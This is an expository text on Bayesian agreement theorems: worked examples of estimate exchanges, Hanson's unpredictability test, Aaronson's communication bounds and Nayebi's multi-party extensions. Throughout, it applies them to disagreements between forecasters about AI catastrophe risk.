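Two people can follow the procedure correctly and still appear to ignore each other. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number n, there is an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 rounds and then suddenly agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) includes a small case that shows how this can happen. The numbers in the grid below are relative weights, multiplied by 36 to make them whole. "In" marks states in the event, and "out" marks states outside it.

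| | Bob's column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's row 1 | 27 in, 9 out | | | | |
| Row 2 | | 27 in | 9 out | | |
| Row 3 | 72 out | 216 in | | | |
| Row 4 | | | 3 in | | 1 out |
| Row 5 | | 729 out | | 2,187 in | |

The true state is in the top left corner. The conversation runs as follows:

- Alice says 3/4. She would say this in every row, so Bob learns nothing.
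- Bob says 1/4. He would have said 1 in column 4 and 0 in column 5, so they cross out both.
- Alice says 3/4 again. With those columns gone, she would have said 1 in row 4 and 0 in row 5.
- Bob says 1/4 again. He would now have said 1 in column 2 and 0 in column 3.
- Alice says 3/4 a third time. Only column 1 is left, and she would have said 0 in row 3.
- Bob can now rule out everything except the top left corner, and he says 3/4.

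Each repeated estimate shows that the speaker was not certain, although they could have been. We can make the disagreement last longer by adding rows and columns around the outside of the table.

Such a standoff is possible but unlikely under Alice and Bob's shared prior. The weights in the top left corner add up to 36 out of a total of 3,280, so this conversation has a probability of about 1 per cent. About two thirds of the time, Bob would be in column 4 and end the conversation by announcing certainty. Longer standoffs are even less likely. So if people often repeat themselves for many rounds, a common prior and perfect reasoning are a poor explanation, although any single case might be an exception.

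### Agreeing without pooling evidence

When the procedure ends, Alice and Bob have the same estimate, but they may not have the same information. Suppose each rolls a fair die in private, and they estimate the probability that both dice show the same number. Alice's estimate is 1/6 whatever she rolls, and so is Bob's. They both announce 1/6, learn nothing from the announcements, and correctly stop there. If they told each other their rolls, they would know whether the numbers matched.

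It can even matter who speaks first. In an example by Polemarchakis, Alice's information picks out a row and Bob's a column, and the six boxes are equally likely. Each box gives the probability of the event if they pooled their evidence (the 1/2 could be any number strictly between 0 and 1):

| | Bob's column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

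The truth is again in the top left box. If Alice starts, she says 1/3. In row 2 she would have said 1/2, so Bob knows that she is in row 1, and he becomes certain that the event occurred. If Bob starts, he says 1/2, which he would also have said in column 2, so Alice can rule out only column 3. Her estimate becomes 1/2, as it would in either row, so they agree on 1/2 and learn nothing more.

In another of Polemarchakis's examples, a public authority announces something that two people both already know, and this prevents them from finding the truth. Without the announcement, Alice's estimate of 1/2 would reveal her row, because she would have said 1/3 or 0 in the other rows. The announcement rules out a state in the 1/3 row, so she would now say 1/2 there too, and her estimate no longer reveals her row.

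Two people who start with the same estimate can still learn something by exchanging it. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90 per cent of the time. Alice and Bob each see one of two tosses, chosen independently at random. Each knows which toss they saw, but not which one the other saw. Both see heads, so each gives a 90 per cent probability that the coin favours heads.

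When Alice announces 90 per cent, Bob learns that she saw heads. There is an even chance that the two of them were assigned the same toss, in which case her observation adds nothing to his. He therefore compares how likely their observations are under each bias:

- If the coin favours heads, the probability that both see heads is 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9) = 0.855.
- If it favours tails, the probability is 0.1 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1) = 0.055.

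His new estimate is 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.055), or about 94 per cent. When he announces it, Alice learns that he saw heads too, so she also moves to 94 per cent and the exchange ends. Pooling their evidence would take them back to 90 per cent if they had seen the same toss, or up to about 99 per cent if they had seen different ones.

According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, cases in which the agreed estimate differs from the one pooling would give are rare. If we picked the probabilities in the prior at random, then with probability 1 the procedure would lead Alice and Bob to the pooled estimate in one step. The dice example depends on all six faces being exactly equally likely. Suppose instead that both dice are slightly uneven, and land on the six faces with probabilities of 16.4, 16.5, 16.6, 16.7, 16.8 and 17.0 per cent. If Alice rolls a six, she puts the chance that Bob has rolled one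 too at 17.0 per cent. She would have announced a different number after any other roll, so Bob can work out what she rolled.

The result offers little reassurance about real disputes, because it relies on unlimited precision. Alice's estimate identifies her roll only if she reports it to a tenth of a percentage point and Bob knows exactly how uneven her die is. If she rounds to the nearest 5 per cent, all six possible estimates become 15 per cent, and Bob again can't tell what she rolled. People who give a probability of catastrophe usually round it, and nobody knows what evidence would have led another person to say 19 per cent instead of 20. They can therefore agree on a number without having pooled what they know.

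### When agreement brings accuracy

Alice and Bob could agree at once by ignoring their evidence and both saying 1/2, as Aaronson notes. Agreement is therefore useful only if it brings them close to what they would believe after pooling their evidence. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) calls this accuracy, and proves that agreement ensures it when the two people's evidence consists of substitutes, meaning that Alice's evidence improves the estimate less if one already has Bob's. Two polls of the same voters are usually substitutes. The dice rolls are the opposite, because one roll is worthless without the other and the two together settle the question.

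To state the condition exactly, let err(X) be the average squared error of the best estimate one can make from the information X. The evidence consists of substitutes if

err(Bob's) − err(both) ≤ err(neither) − err(Alice's).

The left side of the inequality is the value of Alice's evidence to someone who already has Bob's, and the right side is its value to someone who has neither. For the fair dice, the left side is 5/36 and the right side is 0, so the inequality fails. The theorem requires the inequality to hold for the whole grid and for every smaller grid formed from some of its rows and columns.

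If the condition holds and the average squared difference between Alice's and Bob's estimates is at most 4ε, then the average squared distance between either estimate and the pooled one is at most 10ε^(1/3). This is a weak guarantee unless ε is tiny. To guarantee that their estimates are typically within 10 percentage points of the pooled one, Alice and Bob would typically need to be within about 0.006 percentage points of each other. But the bound covers the worst case, and many pairs of people would do much better.

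Frongillo and colleagues also point out that squared error is a poor measure of disagreement about rare catastrophes. By that measure, probabilities of one in a hundred and one in ten billion are very close. The researchers therefore extended the theorem to other measures, including the logarithmic distance that Rosenberg and colleagues used to score cruxes.

Evidence about AI risk may often not consist of substitutes, as the condition requires. Suppose a catastrophe requires both that AI becomes very capable and that it has dangerous goals, and each has an independent probability of 1/2. Alice knows whether AI will become very capable, and Bob knows whether it will have dangerous goals. Alice's knowledge reduces the average squared error by 1/16 on its own but by 1/8 when added to Bob's, so their evidence does not consist of substitutes. The exchange still succeeds. Alice says 1/2 if AI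 will become very capable and 0 if it won't, so Bob can infer what she knows from her estimate. The condition is therefore sufficient for accuracy but not necessary.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, August 2026) studies a version in which people announce what they think is the best action instead of a probability. One of its games shows that people can agree and still usually be wrong. Alice and Bob each receive a random number from 0 to 99 and must name the last two digits of the sum. The reward for a correct answer is very slightly higher if the digits are 00. Whatever number Alice has, every ending is equally likely, so she recommends 00, and Bob does the same. They agree immediately, never change their minds, and are right 1 per cent of the time. If they told each other their numbers, they would always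 be right.

Bedaywi and colleagues also found a lower bound on the reward from lasting agreement, which is agreement where neither person's recommendation would differ whatever they had observed. If two people could earn the full reward by exchanging k bits optimally, lasting agreement earns them at least 2^(−k/2) of it, provided that no reward is negative. For example, if 4 bits would be enough, lasting agreement earns at least a quarter of the full reward. But reaching it can take far longer than exchanging observations directly. As an alternative, Bedaywi and colleagues give an algorithm that designs short conversations in which both people report the broad categories their observations fall into. Telling the other person what kind of evidence one has can therefore be more useful than repeating one's conclusion.

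### What a transcript can reveal

Estimates that jump about or never move during a long argument aren't enough on their own to show that one side is irrational. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 2023 that for any finite sequence of alternating estimates, there is a common prior and a pair of information partitions with which two perfectly rational people would have produced it. The only exception is a sequence in which somebody announces a probability of 0 or 1 and the other person doesn't agree at once.

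The proof works backwards from the end of the conversation. Suppose we already have a grid that produces every estimate after the first, starting with Bob's reply, and we want Alice's first estimate to be 10 per cent.

1. To each of Alice's rows, we add one new state in the event and one outside it. We choose their weights so that her estimate is 10 per cent in every row. Her opening announcement then reveals nothing.
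2. We put all the new states in the event into one new column for Bob, and all the new states outside it into another. In these columns he would announce 1 or 0.
3. Bob announces the estimate we already had for him, which is neither 1 nor 0. Both can therefore cross out the new columns, and the conversation continues as it did in the old grid.

Repeating these steps lets us add any number of estimates to the start of the conversation. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis use this method to construct a conversation in which two people agree on 1/4 for two rounds and then both jump to 3/4. They can also construct one in which an expert's estimate never changes while the other person's moves around before reaching it. So someone may keep the same estimate only because they already have all the relevant evidence.

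Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2021) showed in *Monologues, Dialogues, and Common Priors* that any finite record of a conversation, however long, is consistent with a common prior. Only an infinite record can prove that two people have different priors, as it would if Alice said 2/3 and Bob said 1/3 in every round forever (leaving aside conversations that had no chance of happening).

This means we can't conclude from the estimates alone that anyone in the Forecasting Research Institute study was irrational. Their estimates hardly moved in eight weeks, but none of the final estimates of existential catastrophe was 0 or 1. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis find some hope for polarised public debate in their theorem. That seems optimistic, because the proof lets us invent the prior and the partitions after seeing the conversation. In a real dispute we usually know something about what each side has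 read and how they would have reacted to different evidence, so an explanation that needs a very strange prior is a bad one, even if it fits the transcript.

### How this differs from haggling and from arguments about AI

People who exchange estimates can end up outside the range they started in, because each estimate is evidence about what the other person has seen. A compromise always lies between the two starting positions, as when a buyer who offers 10 and a seller who asks for 90 settle on 50. In Aumann's first coin example, Alice and Bob start at 2/3 and 1/3 and meet at 1/2, which could also be the result of a compromise. But if both had tossed heads, both would have announced 2/3 and then moved to 3/4. Aumann made a related point about the Delphi technique, which collects estimates from experts over several rounds. He wrote that reconciling the estimates makes sense if the experts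 are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ from the start.

People who argue about AI risk mostly exchange arguments, reading lists and possible cruxes, which is a slow and partial way of pooling evidence. When participants in the study reacted to the estimates themselves, they sometimes did something closer to averaging. One skeptic doubled a very low forecast because most of the others were higher. To follow the procedure, that skeptic would have had to work out what a concerned participant must have observed to say 25 per cent, and what the same person would have said after observing something else. The skeptic would then have had to repeat this when the concerned participant heard the skeptics' estimates and still said 25 per cent. Hardly anyone can do this for a question as complicated as AI risk, so it is usually better to describe the evidence directly.

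The procedure suggests that two people who are stuck could usefully ask what each infers from the other hearing their estimate and not moving. If Alice infers nothing, she may think Bob would have given the same number whatever he had read. In that case she learns as little from his estimate as from the 1/6 in the dice example, and repeating it won't help. She needs to hear what he has observed, or to explain why she doesn't trust his judgement.

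## Checking whether the other side's replies are predictable

A record of past estimates can rarely prove that two people have different priors. A more revealing test, while they are still talking, is whether either can say in advance which way the other will disagree. The economist Robin Hanson proved in *Disagreement is unpredictable* (2002) that people with a common prior cannot do this publicly. His result applies at any point in a conversation, whereas Aumann's theorem describes a conversation in which opinions have stopped changing. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked how often real conversations get that far.

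### Why replies should average out to the last estimate

The result builds on the rule that the average of the estimates a person might hold after learning something is the estimate they hold now. In the die example, Alice gives an even number a probability of 1/2 before the referee's hint. The hint is equally likely to move her to 1/3 or 2/3, which average 1/2. The average must stay the same because the hint only divides the same six states into two groups. If Alice expected a hint to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now.

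Aaronson applies the rule to a conversation about whether anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. Bob says 5 per cent and Alice says 90 per cent. If they meet the theorem's conditions, Bob's next estimate should be 90 per cent on average, though he might say 85 or 95, depending on what else he knows. We might have expected him to go up only to 10 or 15 per cent, out of respect for Alice.

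To see why, imagine an onlooker who shares their prior and has heard the conversation, but has no other evidence. Alice would say 90 per cent in every state the onlooker considers possible, so the onlooker's estimate is also 90 per cent, by the same addition as in Aumann's proof. Bob has heard the same conversation and also has his own evidence, so his next estimate is the one the onlooker would reach after learning that evidence. By the rule, the possible values of that estimate average 90 per cent.

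For example, suppose that 1,000 equally likely states fit the conversation so far, and the event happens in 900 of them. Bob's evidence places him either in a group of 600 states, where the event happens in 570, or in the other 400, where it happens in 330. He will say 95 per cent in the first case and 82.5 per cent in the second, and the weighted average is 90 per cent. His earlier estimate of 5 per cent doesn't lower this average, because Alice had already heard it when she gave her own estimate.

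### Why the prediction has to be public

Aaronson states the rule for Alice's own expectation of Bob's reply. That version is slightly too strong, because Alice knows more than the onlooker does. In Aumann's four-state example, the event is {α, δ}, and Alice says 1/2 whether she is in {α, β} or {γ, δ}. If she is in {α, β}, she knows Bob will reply 1/3. If she is in {γ, δ}, he is equally likely to reply 1/3 or 1, so she expects 2/3. The onlooker can't tell which cell she is in and expects 1/2.

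But if Alice shares her prediction, she can no longer expect it to come true. If she tells Bob that his next estimate will be lower than hers, he learns that she is in {α, β}, because she would not have said so in {γ, δ}. He then rules out γ and gives the same estimate as hers, 1/2.

Hanson proved that this happens in general. Let X be Alice's estimate, Y the estimate Bob will give later, and Z Alice's expectation of Y. Let C be the smallest event that is common knowledge between Alice now and Bob at that later time.

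1. C is a union of Alice's cells, so the average of X over C is P(E given C), as in Aumann's proof.
2. C is also a union of the cells Bob will have later, so the average of Y over C is P(E given C) too.
3. In each of Alice's cells, Z is the average of Y. The average of Z over C is therefore the same as the average of Y.
4. It follows that Z − X averages zero over C.
5. If it is common knowledge that Z is at least X, then Z − X is never negative in C. Numbers that are never negative can average zero only if they are all zero, so Z = X.

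The same argument works if it is common knowledge that Z is at most X. The proof doesn't require Bob's evidence to stay the same, so the result holds even if he learns something new before he replies. By contrast, Hanson points out that new private evidence can prevent the announcement procedure from ever reaching agreement.

### How to run the test

Alice and Bob can test whether they meet the conditions without showing each other any evidence. Alice gives her estimate and says whether she expects Bob's next one to be higher or lower than hers on average. Bob then gives his estimate, and they swap roles. According to *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004), if both meet the conditions, their alternating estimates should follow a random walk, in which nobody can publicly predict the direction of the next step. If Alice's predictions keep coming true, at least one condition has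 failed.

A single correct prediction could be luck, but the rule limits how likely that is. Suppose Alice has just said a, and let b be a lower number. From the onlooker's point of view, Bob's possible replies must average a, and none can be above 1, so the probability that he replies with b or less is at most (1 − a)/(1 − b). Similarly, if Bob has just said b, the probability that Alice replies with a or more is at most b/a.

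In the quantum computer example, Bob has at most a 10.5 per cent chance of staying at 5 per cent or below after Alice says 90 per cent. If he does, Alice has at most a 5.6 per cent chance of staying at 90 per cent or above. The probability that both happen is at most 0.6 per cent, and further rounds make it smaller. The same reasoning explains why the long standoff between 3/4 and 1/4 in Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's grid was unlikely. Each of the four replies that kept it going had a probability of at most 1/3, so the probability of all four was at most 1/81, or 1.2 per cent.

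For unlikely events, Alice may be able to predict the direction of Bob's reply even if both are reasoning well, so the test is whether she can predict that his average reply will differ from her own estimate. Suppose she says 20 per cent, and Bob is about to learn for certain whether the event will happen. By her estimate, there is an 80 per cent chance that he will reply 0 and a 20 per cent chance that he will reply 100. His reply will probably be lower than hers, but she still expects it to average 20 per cent. Alice and Bob should therefore record the size of each difference as well as its direction, and repeat the test on several unrelated questions.

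### What happens in experiments

Cowen and Hanson believe real people fail this test all the time. In their example, John says a car is six years old, Mary says three, and Mary can usually predict that John's next estimate will still be more than three. They present this as a widely recognised fact about disagreement, but admit that some such "facts" may be wrong. They also cite an unpublished 2004 laboratory experiment by Hanson and William Nelson, which adds little support because they give neither its design nor its numbers. Two later experiments test parts of the idea.

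Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, gave 48 students a common prior by showing them four urns, one of which would be chosen at random. Each urn had one compartment with mostly red or mostly green balls, and another with mostly black or mostly white ones. The students bet on which of two groups the chosen urn belonged to:

| | Mostly white | Mostly black |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly green | Group 1 | Group 2 |
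| Mostly red | Group 2 | Group 1 |

The students played in groups of six. Each saw one private draw from the red and green compartment, followed by 14 public draws. In half of the games, all the public draws were black or white. In those games, a student who had drawn red would see a run of black balls as evidence for Group 1, while a student who had drawn green would see it as evidence for Group 2. Each additional bet cost a student more, so the number placed on each group showed how likely the student thought that group was.

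After the last draw, the students learned how many bets everyone had placed on each group so far, and bet once more. If they had all been perfect reasoners and this had been common knowledge, they would have agreed. In 9 of the 24 games, they still disagreed. On average, students gave their own earlier bets more than twice as much weight as other people's. This was a mistake, because the group with more bets was the right one in 21 of the 24 games.

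Most of the bias came from about a fifth of the students, who had favoured one group after their first draw, when the evidence was still balanced. They gave their own bets more than ten times the weight of other people's. The remaining students showed no statistically significant bias. Practice didn't help either. The number of students who bet against the majority in the last round rose from two in the first game to five in the second and nine in the third.

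The urn experiment rules out several explanations that are always available in real disputes, because the students all knew what the event was and how likely each urn and each draw was. Andreoni and Mylovanov conclude that the students doubted one another's reasoning. However, the students saw the totals only once, and none of them had to predict anyone else's reply.

Participants made such predictions in Agranov and Detkova's *Beliefs of Others*, an online experiment from January 2024. They estimated the probability that various statements were true, such as that rhino horn contains the same protein as human hair. About 200 participants then saw an earlier participant's estimate for a statement. They knew that this person had received a hint that was correct either 65 or 90 per cent of the time, but not what the hint was. They then predicted the person's next estimate and could win money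 for accuracy.

When the two people's estimates were within 5 points of each other, the predictors expected almost no change on average, as the rule requires. When the estimates were further apart, they expected the average gap to shrink from 39.8 points to 27.3 after a weak hint and 24.8 after a strong one.

Someone who reasons perfectly would also expect a gap to remain if the two people had different priors. Suppose Alice gives a statement 70 per cent and Bob gives it 20 per cent, and neither treats the other's view as evidence. Alice thinks the statement is probably true, so she expects the hint to favour it. She should expect Bob to end up, on average, at about 47 per cent after a strong hint and about 23 per cent after a weak one. Real predictors distinguished much less between strong and weak hints.

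The predictors were generally good at predicting other people's average estimates. They made their largest mistakes when they and the other person held extreme views on opposite sides. In those cases, they expected the hint to bring the other person closer to their own view than it did. But this did not test Hanson's result, because the earlier participants never heard the predictions or the predictors' own estimates. The findings do suggest that people can often foresee a disagreement, at least in private.

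### Applying the test to AI risk

In the 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study, both the concerned participants and the skeptics could safely have predicted that the skeptics' estimates of AI risk would stay far below the concerned group's.

The second prediction is much harder to reconcile with the theorem's conditions. If a concerned participant at 20 per cent talked to a skeptic at 0.12 per cent, the groups' final medians, those conditions would allow the skeptic up to an 80 per cent chance of staying at 0.12 per cent or below after hearing the other estimate, but the concerned participant at most a 0.6 per cent chance of staying at 20 per cent or above. A low estimate that summarised all the public evidence would leave little chance of a later estimate being high, whoever gave it, so the difference doesn't show that the concerned participant is the one reasoning badly.

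However, the medians describe two groups whose members heard many estimates over eight weeks, not two people replying to each other in turn. The eleven skeptics also don't count as eleven separate tests, because they were all estimating the same event and had read much of the same material.

Many participants also did not attribute their changes to the other side's arguments, and some cited news such as the political response to AI. Hanson's result allows for new evidence, so such news does not justify a predictable disagreement. But it makes the small changes in the medians a poor measure of how people responded to each other's estimates. Even so, it is hard to believe that anyone in the study was still unsure which group would give the higher estimates, so at least one of the theorem's conditions very probably failed.

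### What a failed test leaves open

We can't tell from a failed test which condition is false. Cowen and Hanson suggest that if Mary is rational, John is not making good use of her estimate of the car's age. But John may think she is joking or means a different car, Mary may have ignored what he said first, or they may both reason perfectly from different priors. In the Overcoming Bias post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson writes that people do foresee their disagreements, and that whether this makes them irrational depends on whether rational people must share a prior.

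We can also narrow down the cause by asking Alice what Bob would say if he knew everything she knows. Cowen and Hanson point out that even when priors differ, Alice cannot publicly predict how Bob's next estimate will differ from the one he would give with her information. Suppose she has said 90 per cent and he is still at 5. If she answers "still about 5", she thinks they interpret the same evidence differently, and showing him more of it is unlikely to help. If she answers "about 80", she thinks he lacks information that her estimate should have given him, and they should find out whether he misunderstood her estimate or doesn't trust it. In the model, Alice knows Bob's prior exactly, but a real Alice has to guess it, so Bob should answer the same question about himself.

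## How many messages agreement takes

People can fail Hanson's test after a single reply, but they might object that they haven't talked for long enough. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that Alice and Bob's conversation must end in agreement, but they didn't prove that it ends soon. When Aaronson began to study the subject, he suspected that the length of such conversations explained honest disagreement. Two people with a common prior would agree if they told each other everything they knew, but nobody has time for that. If every other way of reaching agreement took nearly as long, perfectly rational people could run out of time and still have different estimates.

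In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, a lecture for high-school students, Aaronson (2015) recalled trying to prove that agreement requires a lot of communication. He found the opposite, and said his intuition "wasn't even close to correct".

### The bound

Exact agreement can take very long, so Aaronson studied a weaker form. Alice and Bob agree within ε with probability 1 − δ if, under their shared prior, the probability that their estimates differ by more than ε is at most δ. He proved that if they keep announcing and revising their estimates, they reach this point after at most 1/(δε²) messages. That limit is 1,000 messages when ε and δ are both 0.1, and 100,000 when ε is 0.01 and δ is still 0.1.

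The bound is the same whether Alice and Bob have each read ten papers or ten thousand. Finding the right answer can take more communication when they know more, but they can agree without finding it. Suppose each holds a list of n random bits, and a table filled with random numbers between 0 and 1 gives the answer for every pair of lists. To find the answer to within 0.1, they would usually need to exchange a number of bits that grows in proportion to n. But when n is large, they agree before saying anything, because each averages over the huge number of lists the other might hold, and both averages are close to 1/2.

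Aaronson's example was the probability that unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by at least 30 centimetres by 2100. He wrote that the world would be a remarkably different place if any two people could, with probability 3/4, bring their estimates of this within 1/4 of each other after an hour's conversation. By his theorem, they would need at most 64 messages, or about one a minute.

The theorem guarantees only that Alice and Bob will probably be close at some point within the first 1/(δε²) messages, and a later message can separate them again. Also, δ is a probability under their shared prior, so in an unlucky state they may stay apart for much longer. Aaronson conjectured that agreement in every state can require a number of bits proportional to n.

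Two people who meet the conditions should therefore expect, before they start, to end up close together. Aaronson observed that opponents in real life rarely begin an argument expecting to persuade or to be persuaded. Alice and Bob can check what they expect by each writing down beforehand how likely they think they are to come within 10 points of each other.

### Why the disagreement can't last

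The proof tracks the average square of a person's estimate. To compute it, we square the estimate the person would have in each state and average the results, weighting each state by its prior probability. Suppose Alice announces her estimate A, and Bob's estimate after hearing it is B.

1. Consider all the states in which Alice would announce the same number. By the rule behind Hanson's result, Bob's new estimates in those states average to that number.
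2. The average of A × B is therefore the same as the average of A².
3. Expanding the square, the average of (B − A)² is the average of B² minus twice the average of A × B plus the average of A². By step 2, this equals the average of B² minus the average of A².
4. If Bob's new estimate still differs from Alice's by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average of (B − A)² is more than δε². So the average square of Bob's estimate is more than δε² above that of Alice's.
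5. Bob now announces B, and the same argument applies to Alice's next estimate. Every message that leaves them far apart raises the average square by more than δε².
6. Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average square can't exceed 1. There can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

In Aumann's four-state example, the quantity rises. The columns below are states 1 to 4, and the event happens in states 1 and 4.

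| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's first estimate | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Bob's first reply | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Alice's second estimate | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 3/8 |
| Bob's second reply | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 3/8 |

The average square rises by 1/12 and then by 1/24. Each increase equals the average squared difference between one row and the next. The average square stops rising when the two people agree in every state.

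We can also understand the result by treating the estimates as a random walk. While Alice and Bob disagree by about ε, each message moves someone's estimate up or down by about ε, and nobody can predict the direction from public information. A walk with steps of that size usually covers the whole distance between 0 and 1 after about 1/ε² steps, and the estimates can't move beyond that range.

### Shorter messages and harder cases

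Counting messages alone could understate how much communication agreement takes, because an exact estimate could have endless decimal places. Aaronson avoided this problem with a version of the theorem in which each message needs only two bits. It uses the onlooker from Hanson's result, who shares the prior and hears every message but has no private evidence. Alice and Bob can both work out the onlooker's estimate. On her turn, Alice says "high" if her estimate is more than ε/4 above the onlooker's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. Bob does the same on his turn.

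The number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²). The constant in the proof is 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce. For ε = δ = 0.1, that gives about three million two-bit messages, roughly as much data as the text of a long novel.

He also looked for cases in which the announcement procedure really is slow. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin many times in private and record +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Call Alice's results x₁, x₂, … and Bob's y₁, y₂, …. The number they want to estimate is

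1/2 + 2ε × (x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + …),

with the total cut off at 0 and 1. At first, Alice can use only x₁, because every other term depends on a toss of Bob's that could go either way. When she announces her estimate, Bob learns x₁. He can now also work out x₁y₁, so he moves 2ε away from her. His reply reveals y₁, which lets her work out y₁x₂, and she moves 2ε away from him. Each message settles one disagreement and creates another of the same size.

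As ε shrinks, the number of messages in Aaronson's construction grows almost as fast as 1/ε², but it is still far below the general bound. For δ = 1/2, the construction takes about 26 messages at ε = 0.01, where the bound is 20,000, and about 1,900 at ε = 0.001, where the bound is 2,000,000.

Alice and Bob can agree much faster in this example. If they stop the usual procedure suddenly, the last toss they mentioned leaves them 2ε apart. In what Aaronson calls the attenuated procedure, they let the conversation fade out instead. For δ = 1/2, Alice sends one message about her first 11 tosses, but replaces some of them with random results. The chance of replacement is 1/11 for the first toss, 2/11 for the second, and so on up to certainty. Bob replies in the same way. Each toss now leaves a disagreement of only 2ε/11, and these mostly cancel out because their directions are random. Two 11-bit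 messages are enough, however small ε is. Alice and Bob then agree while knowing very little about the later tosses, so agreement is again weak evidence of accuracy.

Every procedure requires some communication. If Alice and Bob each hold a random number and want to estimate the average of the two, each needs to know the other's number to within roughly ε. This takes about log₂(1/ε) bits in each direction, or about seven bits for ε = 0.01. Aaronson could not prove that any case requires more than this regardless of the procedure used, so there is a large gap between the amount of communication known to be necessary and the amount his theorem shows is sufficient.

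### Small probabilities of catastrophe

In these results, ε is an absolute distance. At ε = 0.2, the final medians in the 2023 study, 0.12 and 20 per cent, already count as agreement, because they are 19.88 points apart. The table shows what each choice of ε would mean for someone at 0.12 per cent:

| ε | Messages at most (δ = 0.1) | Highest estimate that counts as agreeing with 0.12% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
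| 0.2 | 250 | 20.12% | 168 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10.12% | 84 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 1.12% | 9 |
| 0.001 | 10,000,000 | 0.22% | 1.8 |

The proof gives a better bound for rare events. If the event has probability p under the shared prior, the average square starts at p² or more. It can't end above p, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. It can therefore rise by at most p(1 − p), and the bound becomes p(1 − p)/(δε²). For a prior probability of 0.1 per cent, this reduces the last figure in the table, the most messages two people would need to get within a factor of two of each other, from ten million to about 10,000. Even when p is 1/2, the new bound is a quarter of the original.

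A guarantee with δ = 0.1 is also weak when the event is rare. If the shared prior is 0.1 per cent, the averaging rule gives Alice at most a 0.5 per cent chance of finding evidence that raises her estimate to 20 per cent or more. Those cases matter most, and a guarantee that may fail 10 per cent of the time could fail in all of them. A much smaller δ fixes this. With δ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee covers at least nine tenths of such cases if they are as common as the averaging rule allows, and the improved bound is still only about 200 messages.

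### Larger groups

Arguments about AI risk usually involve more than two people, and not everybody talks to everybody else. In 1990, the computer scientists Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki showed that a group with a common prior will still reach agreement, as long as information can get from each person to every other, even if only through intermediaries. Aaronson found that the number of messages N people need is at most proportional to Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps a message needs to get from one person to another.

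In his procedure, estimates spread from one person to the rest of the group and back, repeatedly. Any two people are linked by a chain of at most 2d steps. If the two ends of the chain differ by ε, some pair of neighbours along it must differ by at least ε/(2d). The progress each message makes depends on the square of the difference between neighbours, so the bound contains d².

If 22 people, the number in the 2023 study, can all write to one another, the bound is 22,000 messages, with ε = δ = 0.1 and constants ignored. If they stand in a line and talk only to their neighbours, d is 21 and the bound rises to almost ten million. A shared forum like the one in the study is therefore a good arrangement. These figures apply to each pair separately, and a 90 per cent chance that all pairs agree at once would require many more messages.

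### When people don't share a prior

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) extends Aaronson's analysis to groups of people and AI systems that need to agree on several topics and may have different priors. Nayebi's topics are goals for AI systems, such as honesty and privacy, but the mathematics applies to any quantities between 0 and 1.

The revised version, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, contains several lower bounds, which are amounts of communication that no procedure of a given kind can always avoid. The most general says that for M topics and N participants, there are cases in which any procedure needs a number of bits proportional to

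M × N² × log(1/ε).

Nayebi concludes that giving AI systems all human values is intractable and that people should settle on a short list. For a dispute about one risk, with 22 people, one topic and ε = 0.01, the bound is only about 3,200 bits, ignoring constants, which is less than a paragraph of text. With all 37 forecasting questions from the 2023 study as topics, it is about 15 kilobytes, or a few pages. The 2025 version of Nayebi's proof uses a case where everybody has the same prior, so this bound does not measure how much communication different priors would add.

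A second bound does. Nayebi measures the distance between two priors, ν, by adding up the differences between the probabilities they give to each state. For example, Alice thinks a die is fair, while Bob gives a six a probability of 1/2 and every other face 1/10. The difference is 1/15 for each of five faces and 1/3 for the six, so ν is 2/3. For procedures in which people first work out a common prior and no single bit can change anyone's odds by more than a fixed factor, the number of bits needed in the worst case is proportional to

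M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where D is the number of states. If a state records the answers to just 100 yes-or-no questions, D is about 10³⁰. Aaronson's bound does not depend on D at all. So by this measure, exchanging evidence is cheap, and the possible expense lies in reconciling priors.

Nayebi also gives a procedure meant to bring people with different priors to agreement, with a number of messages proportional to MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). The participants exchange estimates until some common prior could account for all their current beliefs, and then they all adopt that prior. The argument for the first term is that as long as they disagree, at least one of them can keep using the messages to rule out more states, and this can happen only a limited number of times.

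Ordinary updating doesn't always lead to agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob have no private evidence and start from different priors. Their announcements rule out nothing, so neither has a reason to adopt a new prior, and they can repeat the same two numbers forever. Nayebi's lower bounds are more useful here than the guarantee of eventual agreement, though they too concern the worst case and don't show that any particular dispute takes many messages to settle.

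### Was there enough time in 2023?

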